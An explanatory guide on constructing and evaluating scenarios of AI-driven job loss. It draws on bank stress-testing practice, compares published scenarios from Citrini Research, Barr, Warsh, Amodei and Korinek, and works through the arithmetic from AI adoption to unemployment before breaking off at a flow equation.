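# How to build and judge scenarios of AI-driven economic disruption

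## What scenarios are for, and how they differ from forecasts

A scenario of AI-driven economic disruption describes a path the economy could take if AI took over people's work faster than those people found other work. Such scenarios usually track unemployment, wages, share prices and house prices over a few years, and many end in a recession or something worse. Investors, central bankers and AI companies have published some since early 2026. In one, a memo the investment research firm Citrini (2026) wrote as if from June 2028, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38%.

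Bank supervisors, the officials who check that banks could survive bad times, have spent some two decades working out what a scenario for such times should contain and how to tell a useful one from a merely frightening one. Much of that work carries over to AI and jobs, although supervisors had the advantage of past recessions to draw on.

### A bank asks what it would lose

Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to households and has $1 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Its economists expect unemployment of about 4.5% next year and put the chance of 10% or more at one in twenty. That is a forecast, a statement of what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability. The bank uses the 4.5% path as the baseline for its budget, the expected path from which it will measure any departure.

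Then a director asks what the bank would lose if unemployment reached 10%. That rise in unemployment, together with the lower house prices and incomes that would come with it, is a scenario. It describes a path the economy could take, but nobody claims it is the most likely one. Working out the bank's losses along that path is a stress test.

Suppose the bank earns $300 million a year before loan losses. At 4.5% unemployment, borrowers fail to repay 2% of what they owe, or $200 million, and the bank's capital grows from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. At 10% unemployment, they fail to repay 8%, or $800 million, and capital shrinks to $500 million. If the supervisor requires at least $600 million, the bank would end that year $100 million short.

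The US Federal Reserve does this every year on a larger scale. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* pairs a baseline, in which unemployment is 4.6% for most of 2026 and falls to 4.2% by early 2029, with a "severely adverse" scenario, in which unemployment peaks at 10%. The Federal Reserve runs its scenarios and the banks' own data through a set of models to estimate each bank's revenues, losses and remaining capital. The Federal Reserve (2026) concluded from the 2026 round that 32 large banks could absorb nearly $708 billion of losses and continue lending.

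Even the baseline in that exercise is not the Federal Reserve's own forecast. The Fed keeps it close to the average of a survey of private forecasters and does not endorse it. So a baseline can look exactly like a forecast but serve only as a reference for comparing other scenarios.

### Why supervisors use scenarios they do not expect

Officials say almost everywhere that their scenarios are not forecasts. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned the public not to read its 2026 scenarios as predictions when it announced them. Its standing policy on scenario design describes scenarios as hypothetical paths for assessing whether banks have enough capital. A note under its *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* describes the outcome as "more adverse than expected".

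Banks test against outcomes they don't expect because a single bad year can make them fail. In the example, the 10% scenario has a one-in-twenty chance of happening and would cost the bank $500 million of capital. A manager who thought only in averages would multiply the two and set aside $25 million. That is more than the bank needs in nineteen years out of twenty, but $475 million too little in the other. The board can use the forecast to set a budget, but it needs the scenario to judge whether the bank would survive a bad year.

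Unlikely events also happen. In Citi's *Wild Cards* (2026), a podcast about low-probability, high-impact risks, analysts discussed a list of events they had kept outside their base case, their term for a baseline. A conflict with Iran was on the list, and it broke out shortly after they published. This shows why a reader of the list might have wanted a plan, but it doesn't make the list a good forecast, since a long enough list of unlikely events will usually contain one that occurs.

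Schuermann (2026), writing for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, judges that stress tests did more than the international capital rules to raise American banks' capital. Stress tests appeal to supervisors partly because they make banks comparable. Every bank faces the same scenario at the same time, so a weak result points to a problem at the bank rather than to gloomier assumptions.

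### Plausible, severe and useful

In 2005 the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, asked banks for scenarios that were plausible and severe and that suggested actions to reduce risk. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) turns these three requirements into a procedure. The bank first defines a region of plausible combinations of the factors that drive losses, such as unemployment and house prices, then searches that region for the combination that would most harm its loans and investments. The result is the most severe scenario in the plausible region, and it shows which holdings the bank might want to cut.

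A useful scenario gives its readers a decision to make, as the small bank shows. At 6% unemployment, borrowers might fail to repay 3% of their loans, or $300 million. Earnings cover that exactly, so the board has nothing to decide. Nor does it at 40% unemployment, when the bank fails whatever it does. The 10% scenario leaves a gap of $100 million, which the bank can close by raising capital now or by lending less to its riskiest borrowers. A finance ministry could apply the same test to a scenario of mass AI unemployment by asking whether there is a version in which the unemployment insurance fund runs out of money, and what it would cost to prevent that.

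The Basel Committee's current guidelines, *Stress testing* (2026), still call for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible" and add requirements on how the parts of a scenario fit together. For scenarios of AI job loss, four standards cover most of what a reader needs to check.

Plausibility is how credible it is that a scenario's events could occur together. Mokinski (2017), in *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection*, takes it to mean a non-negligible probability. Rebonato, in *A Financially Justifiable and Practical Implementable Approach to Coherent Stress Testing*, warns against equating it with the probability a statistical model produces. His example is the break-up of the euro, which was very plausible in the summer of 2012 but appeared nowhere in the historical data. Much the same is true of rapid replacement of office workers by AI. Rebonato still wants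 at least an order-of-magnitude estimate of a scenario's probability if the scenario is to decide how much capital a bank holds.

A scenario is internally consistent if all its numbers and events can be true at once. For example, wages, profits and the other parts of national income have to add up to the total.

Severity is how bad a scenario is relative to some benchmark. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025) measures it against past crises, the baseline or the range of possible outcomes. Mokinski instead calls a scenario severe if it would produce a bad test result. The first definition suits AI scenarios better because it separates damage to the economy from damage to banks. As Figueres and colleagues point out, a rise in interest rates can hurt the economy while widening banks' margins. Likewise, a wave of layoffs among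 professionals with large savings might reduce restaurants' sales long before it caused losses for mortgage lenders.

The Basel Committee uses "feedback" to mean the shocks that spread from the institutions hit first to the wider economy and the rest of the financial system. Job losses can also create feedback when people who lose their pay spend less, shops lose sales, and some shop workers lose their jobs as a result. A scenario that leaves out these further effects is probably too mild, but an author who simply assumes that they never end is assuming the crisis rather than explaining it.

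### Four terms about work and income

Displacement is the loss of people's work to AI. Displaced workers are not necessarily unemployed. An analyst who loses a job to software and takes up food delivery still counts as employed, but on a much lower income. Reinstatement is the creation of new work for people, which offsets displacement. New work has kept appearing over the past two centuries, and economists who doubt the alarming scenarios tend to rely on that record.

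Citrini accepts that new jobs have followed past waves of automation but argues that AI breaks the pattern. Its reasoning is that earlier new jobs needed humans to do them, whereas AI keeps improving at the tasks displaced people would turn to. Its memo includes some new jobs, such as AI safety researchers and infrastructure technicians, but in its scenario dozens of old roles disappear for each new one, and the new ones pay a fraction as much. Citrini assumed that ratio rather than measuring it, and the outcome depends heavily on it. If new work for people appeared at anything like its historical pace, the same displacement would lead to a much milder outcome.

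The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If an economy earns $100 and workers receive $60, the labor share is 60%. If AI then lets firms produce the same output with $6 less in wages, and the owners keep the difference, total income is still $100 but the labor share falls to 54%.

Whether that shift hurts demand depends on the marginal propensity to consume, which is the share of an extra dollar of income that its recipient spends. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 30. Moving $6 from workers to owners then cuts consumer spending by $3.60, even though nobody's output has fallen. Owners may invest what they do not spend, for example in data centers, and some of that money then goes to construction crews as wages.

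### A story that readers treat as a forecast

The Citrini memo states at the start that it is "a scenario, not a prediction". The rest reads like a report of past events, with dated headlines and unemployment figures given to one decimal place. It does not give a probability for any of these events.

This form protects its authors in a way that a forecast would not. A forecaster who had given 10% unemployment in June 2028 an 80% chance would look bad if the figure came in at 4.5%. Citrini would not, because it said from the start that it was describing a possibility. If the figure comes in near 10%, though, many people will remember the memo as a prophecy. No single outcome can refute a scenario, but critics can compare its dated figures with the data one at a time, and they can fault it if its numbers conflict or its chain of causes is far-fetched.

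Readers paid little attention to the distinction between a scenario and a forecast. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), that week's dip in share prices may have been the first that a self-published work of fiction helped cause. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) placed the memo in a debate that had moved from distant dystopia to "near-term risks". Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded with a report by its strategist Frank Flight that, according to Fortune (2026), contrasted the memo's account with current economic data.

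Current data are stronger evidence against a forecast about the present than against a scenario about 2028, because an economy that looks stable in February 2026 could still be in crisis two years later. Current data still matter, because Citrini dates the first wave of AI layoffs to early 2026. A labor market without such layoffs is evidence against the path it describes, even if other paths to the same crisis remain open.

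The prediction market Kalshi went further and put a price on the story. Trading opened on February 25, 2026, according to Octagon AI, three days after the memo came out. The bet pays if at least three of five things happen before July 2028:

- unemployment above 10%
- a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500 share index
- a fall of more than 10% in a year in house prices in any of six large cities
- a labor share below 50%
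- consumer prices lower than a year earlier

Traders first put the chance at about one in ten, and by March at over 30%.

That number is a forecast, but not quite of the Citrini scenario, because none of the five conditions mentions AI. The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 would have met three of them. Share prices fell by more than half, house prices in Phoenix and Los Angeles dropped by well over 10% in a year, and by mid-2009 consumer prices were lower than a year earlier. A trader who expected an ordinary crash could buy the contract without believing the scenario's claims about AI.

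### Resilience, policy and persuasion

The Basel Committee lets a scenario's design depend on the test's purpose, and the published AI scenarios serve at least three purposes that call for different designs.

A scenario for testing resilience needs numbers more than a plot. The Federal Reserve supplies 28 variables for thirteen quarters but only a few sentences of story, in which investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk and a global recession follows. Schuermann describes the choice of severity as an expression of risk appetite, since a supervisor who will tolerate less risk has to test against something worse. The cause still matters because it affects who loses income. In Citrini's story, well-paid professionals with good credit lose their incomes, and a bank that came safely through 10% unemployment in a conventional recession might have lent heavily to them.

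Policymakers need a scenario to state the cause of job losses, because the remedy depends on it. If firms are laying people off because customers have stopped buying, a central bank can cut interest rates and expect some of the jobs to return. If software now does the work, lower rates may not bring those jobs back, and retraining or income support may matter more. Officials also want several paths rather than one, run with and without the measure they are considering. Federal Reserve officials have set out their own scenarios for AI. The Basel Committee notes that authorities may also use test results, where appropriate, to set rules for the financial system as a whole, and that the risks they look for may include second-round effects.

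A writer who wants to persuade does better with one vivid scenario than with several. Citrini said it hoped its memo would leave readers better prepared for unlikely but damaging outcomes. Two days after publication, co-author Alap Shah, chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, was calling for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). That isn't improper, and a persuasive scenario may still be sound. But an author who favors a remedy has a reason to choose assumptions that make it look necessary. In the memo, the US government is only starting to consider proposals in June 2028, when unemployment is already above 10%. A bank or finance ministry that uses the scenario should run a version in which the government acts a year earlier, to see how much of the crisis remains.

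## The published scenarios of AI job loss

The published scenarios differ on how much office work AI will take over and on what happens to the people who did it. In the mildest, displaced workers find other jobs and the economy grows a little faster. In Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), AI works as well as its makers hoped, and a recession and a financial crash follow. That memo is the most detailed of the scenarios and the one that moved markets.

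### Software prices and layoffs in 2026

The memo's story begins in late 2025, when coding agents, AI programs that write and test software with little supervision, improve sharply. A competent developer can now copy the core of a business software product in weeks. The copy isn't perfect, but a company that pays $500,000 a year for the original can credibly threaten to build its own. In the summer of 2026, a purchasing manager at a large company makes that threat to a salesperson seeking a 5% price rise, and gets a 30% discount instead.

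In this scenario, layoffs start in early 2026 and at first raise profits and share prices. By October the S&P 500 is close to 8,000. That month ServiceNow, a real company that sells software for managing office work, reports that growth in its new contracts has slowed from 23% to 14%. It charges by the user, so a customer that cuts 15% of its staff also cancels 15% of its licenses. ServiceNow responds by cutting 15% of its own workforce and spending the savings on AI, as its customers did. Its shares fall 18%.

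In Citrini Research's example, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. In the memo's scenario, weak demand does not slow the spread of AI, because companies buy it to save money and want to save more when sales are poor. Chipmakers and data-center owners in the scenario therefore keep doing well long after the rest of the economy has started to decline.

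In this scenario, US job openings fall below 5.5 million by October 2026, down 15% from a year earlier. Most of the decline is in software, finance and consulting, while openings in construction, healthcare and the trades hold steady. The unemployment rate has not yet jumped. Bond investors are the first to worry about consumer spending, and the interest rate on ten-year government debt drops from 4.3% to 3.2% over the next four months.

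### Shopping agents and the recession of 2027

In early 2027 ordinary people begin to leave their shopping to AI agents, which run in the background on phones and laptops. The agents compare prices on everything, cancel forgotten subscriptions and look for cheaper insurance every year. Businesses that depend on customers' impatience or habit lose their income, with travel booking sites among the first. Real estate agents for home buyers, who used to take 2.5% to 3% of the price in big cities, now get less than 1%. Dozens of new delivery apps pass 90% to 95% of the delivery fee to the driver, and the profit margins of DoorDash, the food delivery company, nearly disappear.

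Card companies are affected next. Shops pay a fee of 2% to 3% on card purchases, and the agents avoid it by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value in dollars. In April 2027 Mastercard reports that growth in purchases on its cards has slowed from 5.9% to 3.4%, and its shares fall 9% the next day.

The damage then spreads from companies to households. In the memo, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs but account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, which households can easily cut. One of them, a product manager on $180,000 a year, loses her job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. Others also move into driving and service work, which pushes down pay for the people already in those jobs. Professionals who still have work start saving more in case they lose their jobs too.

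In Citrini Research's scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Spending falls later than employment because well-paid people can live on savings for two or three quarters. The US is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. In the third quarter, new claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000, the most since April 2020.

The scenario's harm extends beyond the US. India exports more than $200 billion of computer services a year, mostly because its programmers are cheaper, but coding agents cost even less. The rupee loses 18% against the dollar in four months, and by early 2028 the International Monetary Fund has begun preliminary talks with the Indian government.

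### Defaults, the November crash and June 2028

The financial part of the story starts with private credit, loans that investment funds make in place of banks. In the memo it grows from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion in 2026. Much of the money went into buyouts of software companies, on the assumption that their customers would renew every year. In April 2027 the rating agency Moody's downgrades $18 billion of this debt. In September the customer-service software company Zendesk breaches the terms of a $5 billion loan, and its lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar.

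Most commentators in the story expect the losses to stop there. Investors in private credit funds have committed their money for seven to ten years, so they can't all withdraw it at once as bank depositors can. But the large fund managers have bought life insurers and invested policyholders' savings in the same loans. In November 2027 state regulators move to make insurers hold more capital against these loans. The insurers must raise money or sell loans, but few investors want to provide the money or buy the loans. Shares in Apollo, a fund manager that owns a large insurer, fall 22% in two days, and the wider market crashes.

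On June 30, 2028, the date on the memo, the position is as follows:

- Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak.
- House prices are down 11% in a year in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin.
- The labor share has fallen to 46%, from 56% in 2024.
- Federal tax receipts for the first quarter were 12% below official projections.

Late mortgage payments have increased in cities with many technology workers but are still far below the levels of 2008. If the mortgage market breaks, Citrini Research expects the fall in share prices to rival the 57% drop in the last financial crisis, which would take the S&P 500 to about 3,500.

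Congress has passed nothing. One proposal, the Transition Economy Act, would pay displaced workers directly, funded partly by a tax on AI computing. Another, the Shared AI Prosperity Act, would give the public a share of the returns from AI and pay it out to households. The two parties are arguing over these proposals in an election year.

In the memo, a single loop with "no natural brake" drives the whole sequence: layoffs weaken spending, weaker spending leads to more use of AI, and more use of AI leads to more layoffs. Although the memo puts dates on its headlines, it gives only one unemployment rate, the 10.2% at the end, and no path from today's rate to that one.

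### How markets reacted

The memo came out on a Sunday. Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an issue of a financial technology newsletter, that it moved the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies by 821 points, a little under 2%. DoorDash fell 6.6%, the private-credit manager KKR 9% and IBM nearly 13%. Linas also reports that 16 million people read the memo on the social network X. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, was among those who shared it.

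The newsletter attributes the entire fall to the memo, which probably overstates the memo's effect. DoorDash and KKR both appear in the story, but IBM, which fell furthest, does not, so other news presumably contributed. Bloomberg attributed only part of the fall to the memo and noted that fears about AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year. Some investors had worried about cheaper Chinese competitors and others about a bubble.

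The fall in share prices shows how nervous shareholders were in February 2026. It is weak evidence about the scenario, since prices moved before any of the memo's later events could have happened.

### Barr's three paths

Five days before the memo appeared, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described three paths in a speech to business economists in New York, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). He had used scenarios of this kind in earlier speeches.

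On the first path, AI spreads much as electricity and personal computers did, perhaps a bit faster. Productivity grows at least as quickly as in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some occupations shrink and new ones appear. Unemployment may rise for a while because people have the wrong skills, but many retrain, and wages rise faster than prices. Barr cites one estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. The top of that range would match the contribution of the internet and related technology in the late 1990s.

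Barr calls the second path a "jobless boom". In it, AI improves exponentially and companies adopt it very fast. Software agents take over professional and service jobs, and robots and driverless vehicles take over factory and transport jobs. Start-ups built around AI drive older firms out of business. Unemployment becomes widespread, and over time many people stop looking for work because no employer needs them. The remaining jobs are in a few manual or highly skilled trades, or in roles where customers want to deal with a person. Output grows at an unprecedented rate, and Barr says society would have to rethink the safety net so that the gains did not all go to a small group of owners and "AI superstars".

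On the third path, AI progress stalls, perhaps for lack of training data, electricity or capital. AI handles easy tasks but not complex projects, and gives productivity a modest boost that fades. Barr says the main danger then moves from workers to the financial system, because companies will have borrowed heavily to build data centers that too few customers want to use. One estimate puts the new debt at $1 trillion over five years. He compares this danger with the railroad bankruptcies that weakened American banks before the Panic of 1893, and with the fiber-optic cables that telecom companies overbuilt around 2000.

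In Barr's scenarios, lenders get into trouble mainly when AI disappoints, and the losses fall on those who financed data centers. In the Citrini memo, AI's success causes the losses, which fall on those who financed software companies or gave mortgages to well-paid professionals.

Barr gave no unemployment figures for any of the three scenarios. He said that research so far fits the gradual path best but does not rule out the others. His base case is that the disruption will be painful but fairly short. He also warned that officials might struggle at the time to tell a temporary downturn from a permanent fall in demand for workers.

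### Warsh's three scenarios

In Citrini's scenario, Kevin Warsh is chair of the Federal Reserve and tries to explain the crash at an emergency meeting in November 2027. Warsh did become chair, and he presented his own scenarios on November 16, 2026, at a Federal Reserve conference in San Francisco. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes them at length.

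In the best case, AI raises productivity, workers and owners share the gains, and the economy grows persistently faster than its long-run average while staying close to full employment. In the second case, growth is still above average, but AI replaces some workers instead of helping them. Those workers can't move easily into other jobs, and unemployment rises above the level economists associate with full employment.

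In the third scenario, AI disappoints after years of heavy investment and rising share prices. Shares fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. Stan (2026) also reported in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* that the economy would eventually recover, but without the productivity gains.

Warsh's cases resemble Barr's three paths, but his middle one is much milder. Barr imagined a large part of the population becoming almost unemployable, whereas Warsh spoke of "substantial labor market disruption". Warsh also called the rise in unemployment in the third case "more notable", apparently meaning larger than in the second. If so, he expects more people to lose their jobs when AI fails than when it succeeds, the opposite of what happens in the Citrini memo.

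Warsh called these outcomes "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He added that one could draw many others, "probably including one that will prove most accurate".

He said the Federal Reserve's staff had begun to generate scenarios with simplified models, but the press reports of his speech give no figures from them. A staff paper from the same year, Carollo, Crane and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), measures what AI has done to investment, prices and jobs so far rather than modeling scenarios. It finds small and mixed effects on the labor market.

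Warsh used the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, explains that President Trump had issued an executive order requiring federal agencies to use "super intelligence". A search of federal documents therefore needs both terms, because "AI" alone will miss some recent ones and "super intelligence" alone will miss Barr's speech and the staff paper.

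### Amodei's warning

The best-known figures on AI and unemployment predate all of these scenarios. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means between mid-2026 and mid-2030. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

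The economy Amodei imagined is closer to Barr's jobless boom than to Citrini's crash. In the Axios interview he described growth of 10% a year, a balanced budget and a fifth of people out of work, and he suggested taxing AI companies' revenue to spread the gains. His warning is hard to classify because it has numbers and a deadline, like a forecast, but he said only that it "could" happen and gave no probability. He also did not describe how losing half of entry-level jobs would lead to 20% unemployment.

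### Two economic models

Economists have tried to use models to supply those steps. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh consider a future in which AI eventually reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do everything people can. They divide all work into tasks of differing complexity and assume that computers master harder tasks over time. Both machines and people can do the tasks that computers have mastered, while only people can do the rest.

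Wages in this model depend on how fast automation advances relative to the supply of machines. While plenty of tasks still require a person, cheap machines make everything else more productive, so the remaining human work becomes more valuable and wages rise. If automation outpaces the supply of machines, too many people compete for the remaining human tasks. Some have to take tasks that machines can also do, where they can earn no more than a machine would cost. Wages can therefore fall well before machines can do every task.

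Korinek and Suh compare a business-as-usual path with two paths to full automation, one taking about twenty years and the other about five. Wages eventually collapse on both automation paths, but if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. Nobody in the model is unemployed, because pay falls until everyone has work. The model can describe a collapse in workers' living standards, but it can't produce an unemployment rate to compare with Citrini's 10.2%.

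Korinek's later work with other economists adds unemployment. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model in which workers displaced from cognitive jobs have to search for work in other occupations. A user chooses how fast AI improves, and the model calculates what happens to output, wages, the labor share and unemployment between 2026 and 2030. The Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026. The three scenarios are:

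- **Modest change.** AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment.
- **Substantial change.** By 2030 output is up by 8%, and employment in cognitive work is down by 4%.
- **Extreme change.** By 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The economy grows by 15% a year, a rate at which it would double in about five years. The labor share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

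Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, whose answers varied widely. The median respondent's expectations matched the scenario of substantial change. The survey measures public expectations and does not show how likely the scenario is.

The extreme scenario resembles the Citrini memo in its labor share and perhaps in its unemployment rate. Its labor share is 45%, close to the memo's 46%, although the two start from different levels. If cognitive workers hold about half of all jobs, as white-collar workers do in the memo, then having one in five of them out of work would by itself put unemployment at nearly 10%. But the extreme scenario's economy is growing by 15% a year, while the memo's has been through a recession and a crash. The two scenarios project fairly similar losses for workers but differ on whether those losses hurt everyone else too.

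This model is linked to the Federal Reserve through Charles Jones, one of its authors and a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page lists him as one of three leaders of the task force behind the conference where Warsh spoke. The other two are the investor Marc Andreessen and Asha Sharma, an executive at Microsoft. All three leaders have ties to companies that build or finance AI, which will be relevant to judging the task force's report. Jones's role does not show that the Federal Reserve's staff are using the Anthropic Institute's model.

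### The scenarios side by side

The table lists the scenarios in order of publication. None includes a probability, and only Citrini's includes figures for share prices and house prices.

| Author and date | Horizon | Variables given numbers | Mechanism | Policy response assumed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | About 5 or 20 years to full automation | Output and wages | Automation races against the supply of machines | None in the main scenarios | None |
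| Amodei, May 2025 | 1 to 5 years | Entry-level white-collar jobs, unemployment, growth | AI replaces junior office workers | None; suggested a tax on AI revenue | None |
| Barr, February 17, 2026 | Not stated | None for jobs or unemployment | Gradual adoption, a jobless boom, or stalled AI | None; said a jobless boom would require a new safety net | None; found gradual adoption the best fit so far |
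| Citrini Research, February 22, 2026 | June 2028 | Unemployment, share and house prices, labor share, job openings, tax receipts and others | Layoffs cut spending, which leads to more AI, more layoffs and loan defaults | Bills under discussion, none passed | None |
| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026 | 2030 | Output, labor share, cognitive employment, unemployment | AI automates cognitive work, and displaced workers search for other jobs | None stated | None |
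| Warsh, November 16, 2026 | Not stated | None reported | Shared gains, displacement, or a fall in share prices after AI disappoints | None stated | None; called them illustrative |

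## Turning an assumption about AI into a path for unemployment

Most published scenarios leave out the arithmetic that connects their claim about AI to their claim about jobs. That arithmetic takes only one equation and about half a dozen numbers, most of them very uncertain. It is mainly useful for showing which number affects the result most.

### The specification sheet

An author should write down the scenario's purpose, horizon, baseline and variables before choosing any numbers, because it is tempting to adjust them later to suit the story. Suppose a state government wants to know whether its unemployment insurance fund could survive a wave of AI job losses. Its sheet might look like this:

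| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the fund needs more money before 2028 |
| Horizon | Monthly, from November 2026 to June 2028 |
| Baseline | Unemployment stays at 4.0% |
| AI assumption | How much office work AI does by June 2028 |
| Variables | Workplaces using AI, jobs cut or left unfilled, people losing and finding jobs each month, unemployment, size of the labor force |
| Left out at first | Lower spending by people who lose their pay, loan defaults, government action |

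The baseline needs a recent starting point. The Federal Reserve's 4.6% for 2026 is already too high, because the November rate was 4.0%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The rate fell that month even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labor force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by 178,000. The sheet therefore lists the size of the labor force as well as unemployment.

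### From tasks to jobs

About 80 million Americans do office work, if Citrini Research is right that office jobs are half of all US jobs. Suppose AI can do 40% of that work, measured in hours. Barr notes that researchers usually estimate this share by comparing descriptions of each occupation's tasks with assumptions about what AI could feasibly do. The estimates go out of date quickly, since one from 2023 was based on much weaker AI. Any share from 30% to 70% seems defensible.

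Firms will not pay AI to do everything it can do. Suppose an employee who costs $40 an hour takes an hour to write a report. AI writes it for $4, but the employee spends 15 minutes checking it, which adds $10 and brings the total to $14. If the price of AI falls tenfold in a year, roughly the pace of recent years, the total drops only to $10.40. Lower AI prices make many more tasks worth giving to AI at first, but after that the cost of checking matters more. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) presents an economic model in which every AI-assisted task likewise requires a fixed amount of human review. For the example unemployment path, we assume that half of what AI can do is worth paying for.

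The data on AI adoption are better. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American workplaces now use AI. Barr gave the figure for December 2025 as 17%. Both figures date from after the bureau broadened its question, so they are roughly comparable, and they imply a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a month. At that pace, 38% of workplaces would use AI by June 2028. Six months ago, firms underestimated the current rate by 2.3 percentage points.

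The share of workers affected is probably higher than the share of workplaces, because large employers adopt sooner. Some employees also use AI without telling their managers. One study that Barr cites found that generative AI spread through workplaces as fast as computers did after the IBM PC. But reorganizing work around AI is a much bigger change than using it. In a 2025 McKinsey survey of mostly large firms, 88% used AI somewhere, and most were still experimenting. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings. The example assumes that employers of half of all office workers will have reorganized work around AI by June 2028.

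The evidence is thinnest on what firms do with the time they save. They can cut jobs, leave vacancies unfilled, or keep everyone and produce more. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in an economy with about 1.6 million a month overall. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people quit. Barr cites a New York Fed survey in which far more firms planned to retrain staff than to lay them off. Lichtenberg also cites the political writer Richard Hanania, who suggests less flattering reasons for keeping people, such as a manager's wish to have someone to share the blame.

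If AI makes a service cheaper and customers buy much more of it, the firm may still need as many people as before. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a small labor market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI competes for jobs. When customers responded weakly to lower prices, AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points. When they responded strongly, the increase nearly vanished, although AI did about a third of the work in both cases. The parameters are invented, so the sizes of these effects mean little for a real economy, but a scenario's author should state how strongly customers are assumed to respond to lower prices.

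*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have tended to automate when the economy slows. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies upended, employment fell an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. A scenario with a recession in its baseline should therefore assume more AI layoffs than one without.

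Multiplying the four shares gives the number of office jobs lost by June 2028. The low, middle and high values below are all judgments.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work AI can do | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Part of that worth paying for | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Office workers whose employers reorganize around AI | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Saved time that becomes fewer jobs | 25% | 50% | 80% |
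| **Office jobs lost** | **0.9%, or 0.7 million** | **5%, or 4 million** | **36%, or 29 million** |

The highest result is 40 times the lowest, although no single assumption varies by much more than a factor of three. Better AI would push up all four values together, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the high column as an unlikely coincidence.

Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers over a decade, which is about 15 million people, or 125,000 a month. By this rough check, the middle column is already faster, at about 210,000 a month.

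### New work, and people who stop looking

New work offsets some of these losses. *Tackling AI's Labor Paradox* (Daly, 2026) cites an International Monetary Fund study that found about 10% of jobs are now skilled jobs of kinds that did not exist before. People in those jobs spend money on services, which creates more jobs, though usually poorly paid ones. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, shares Citrini's concern that AI could automate the new jobs too. He added that economists can easily see which jobs are disappearing but can't easily identify which will replace them.

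Some of the new work is already visible. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 above its normal trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished. For the longer run, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* tests for both effects using data on 84 industries. The estimated loss in the baseline is only 1.4 times its standard error, and the estimated gain from later arrivals is smaller than its own standard error. Giving every industry equal weight turns the loss into a gain. This evidence is too weak to establish a single rate of new work, so a scenario's author has to try several.

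Some people who lose their jobs will stop looking for work, and the official unemployment rate doesn't count them. In August 2026, 5.7 million Americans outside the labor force wanted a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Counting them as unemployed would have raised that month's rate from 4.1% to 7.3%. Many were outside the labor force for reasons unrelated to AI, such as illness or caring for children. But if half of displaced office workers retired early or went back to college, the unemployment rate would reflect only about half of the job losses. A scenario should therefore give the size of the labor force alongside the rate. Year-to-year comparisons need some care, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) revises its population estimates annually, and the revisions can look like people leaving work.

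### The flow equation

Unemployment works like the water level in a bath with the tap running and the drain open. Let u be the unemployment rate, s the share of workers who lose their jobs each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find one. Then

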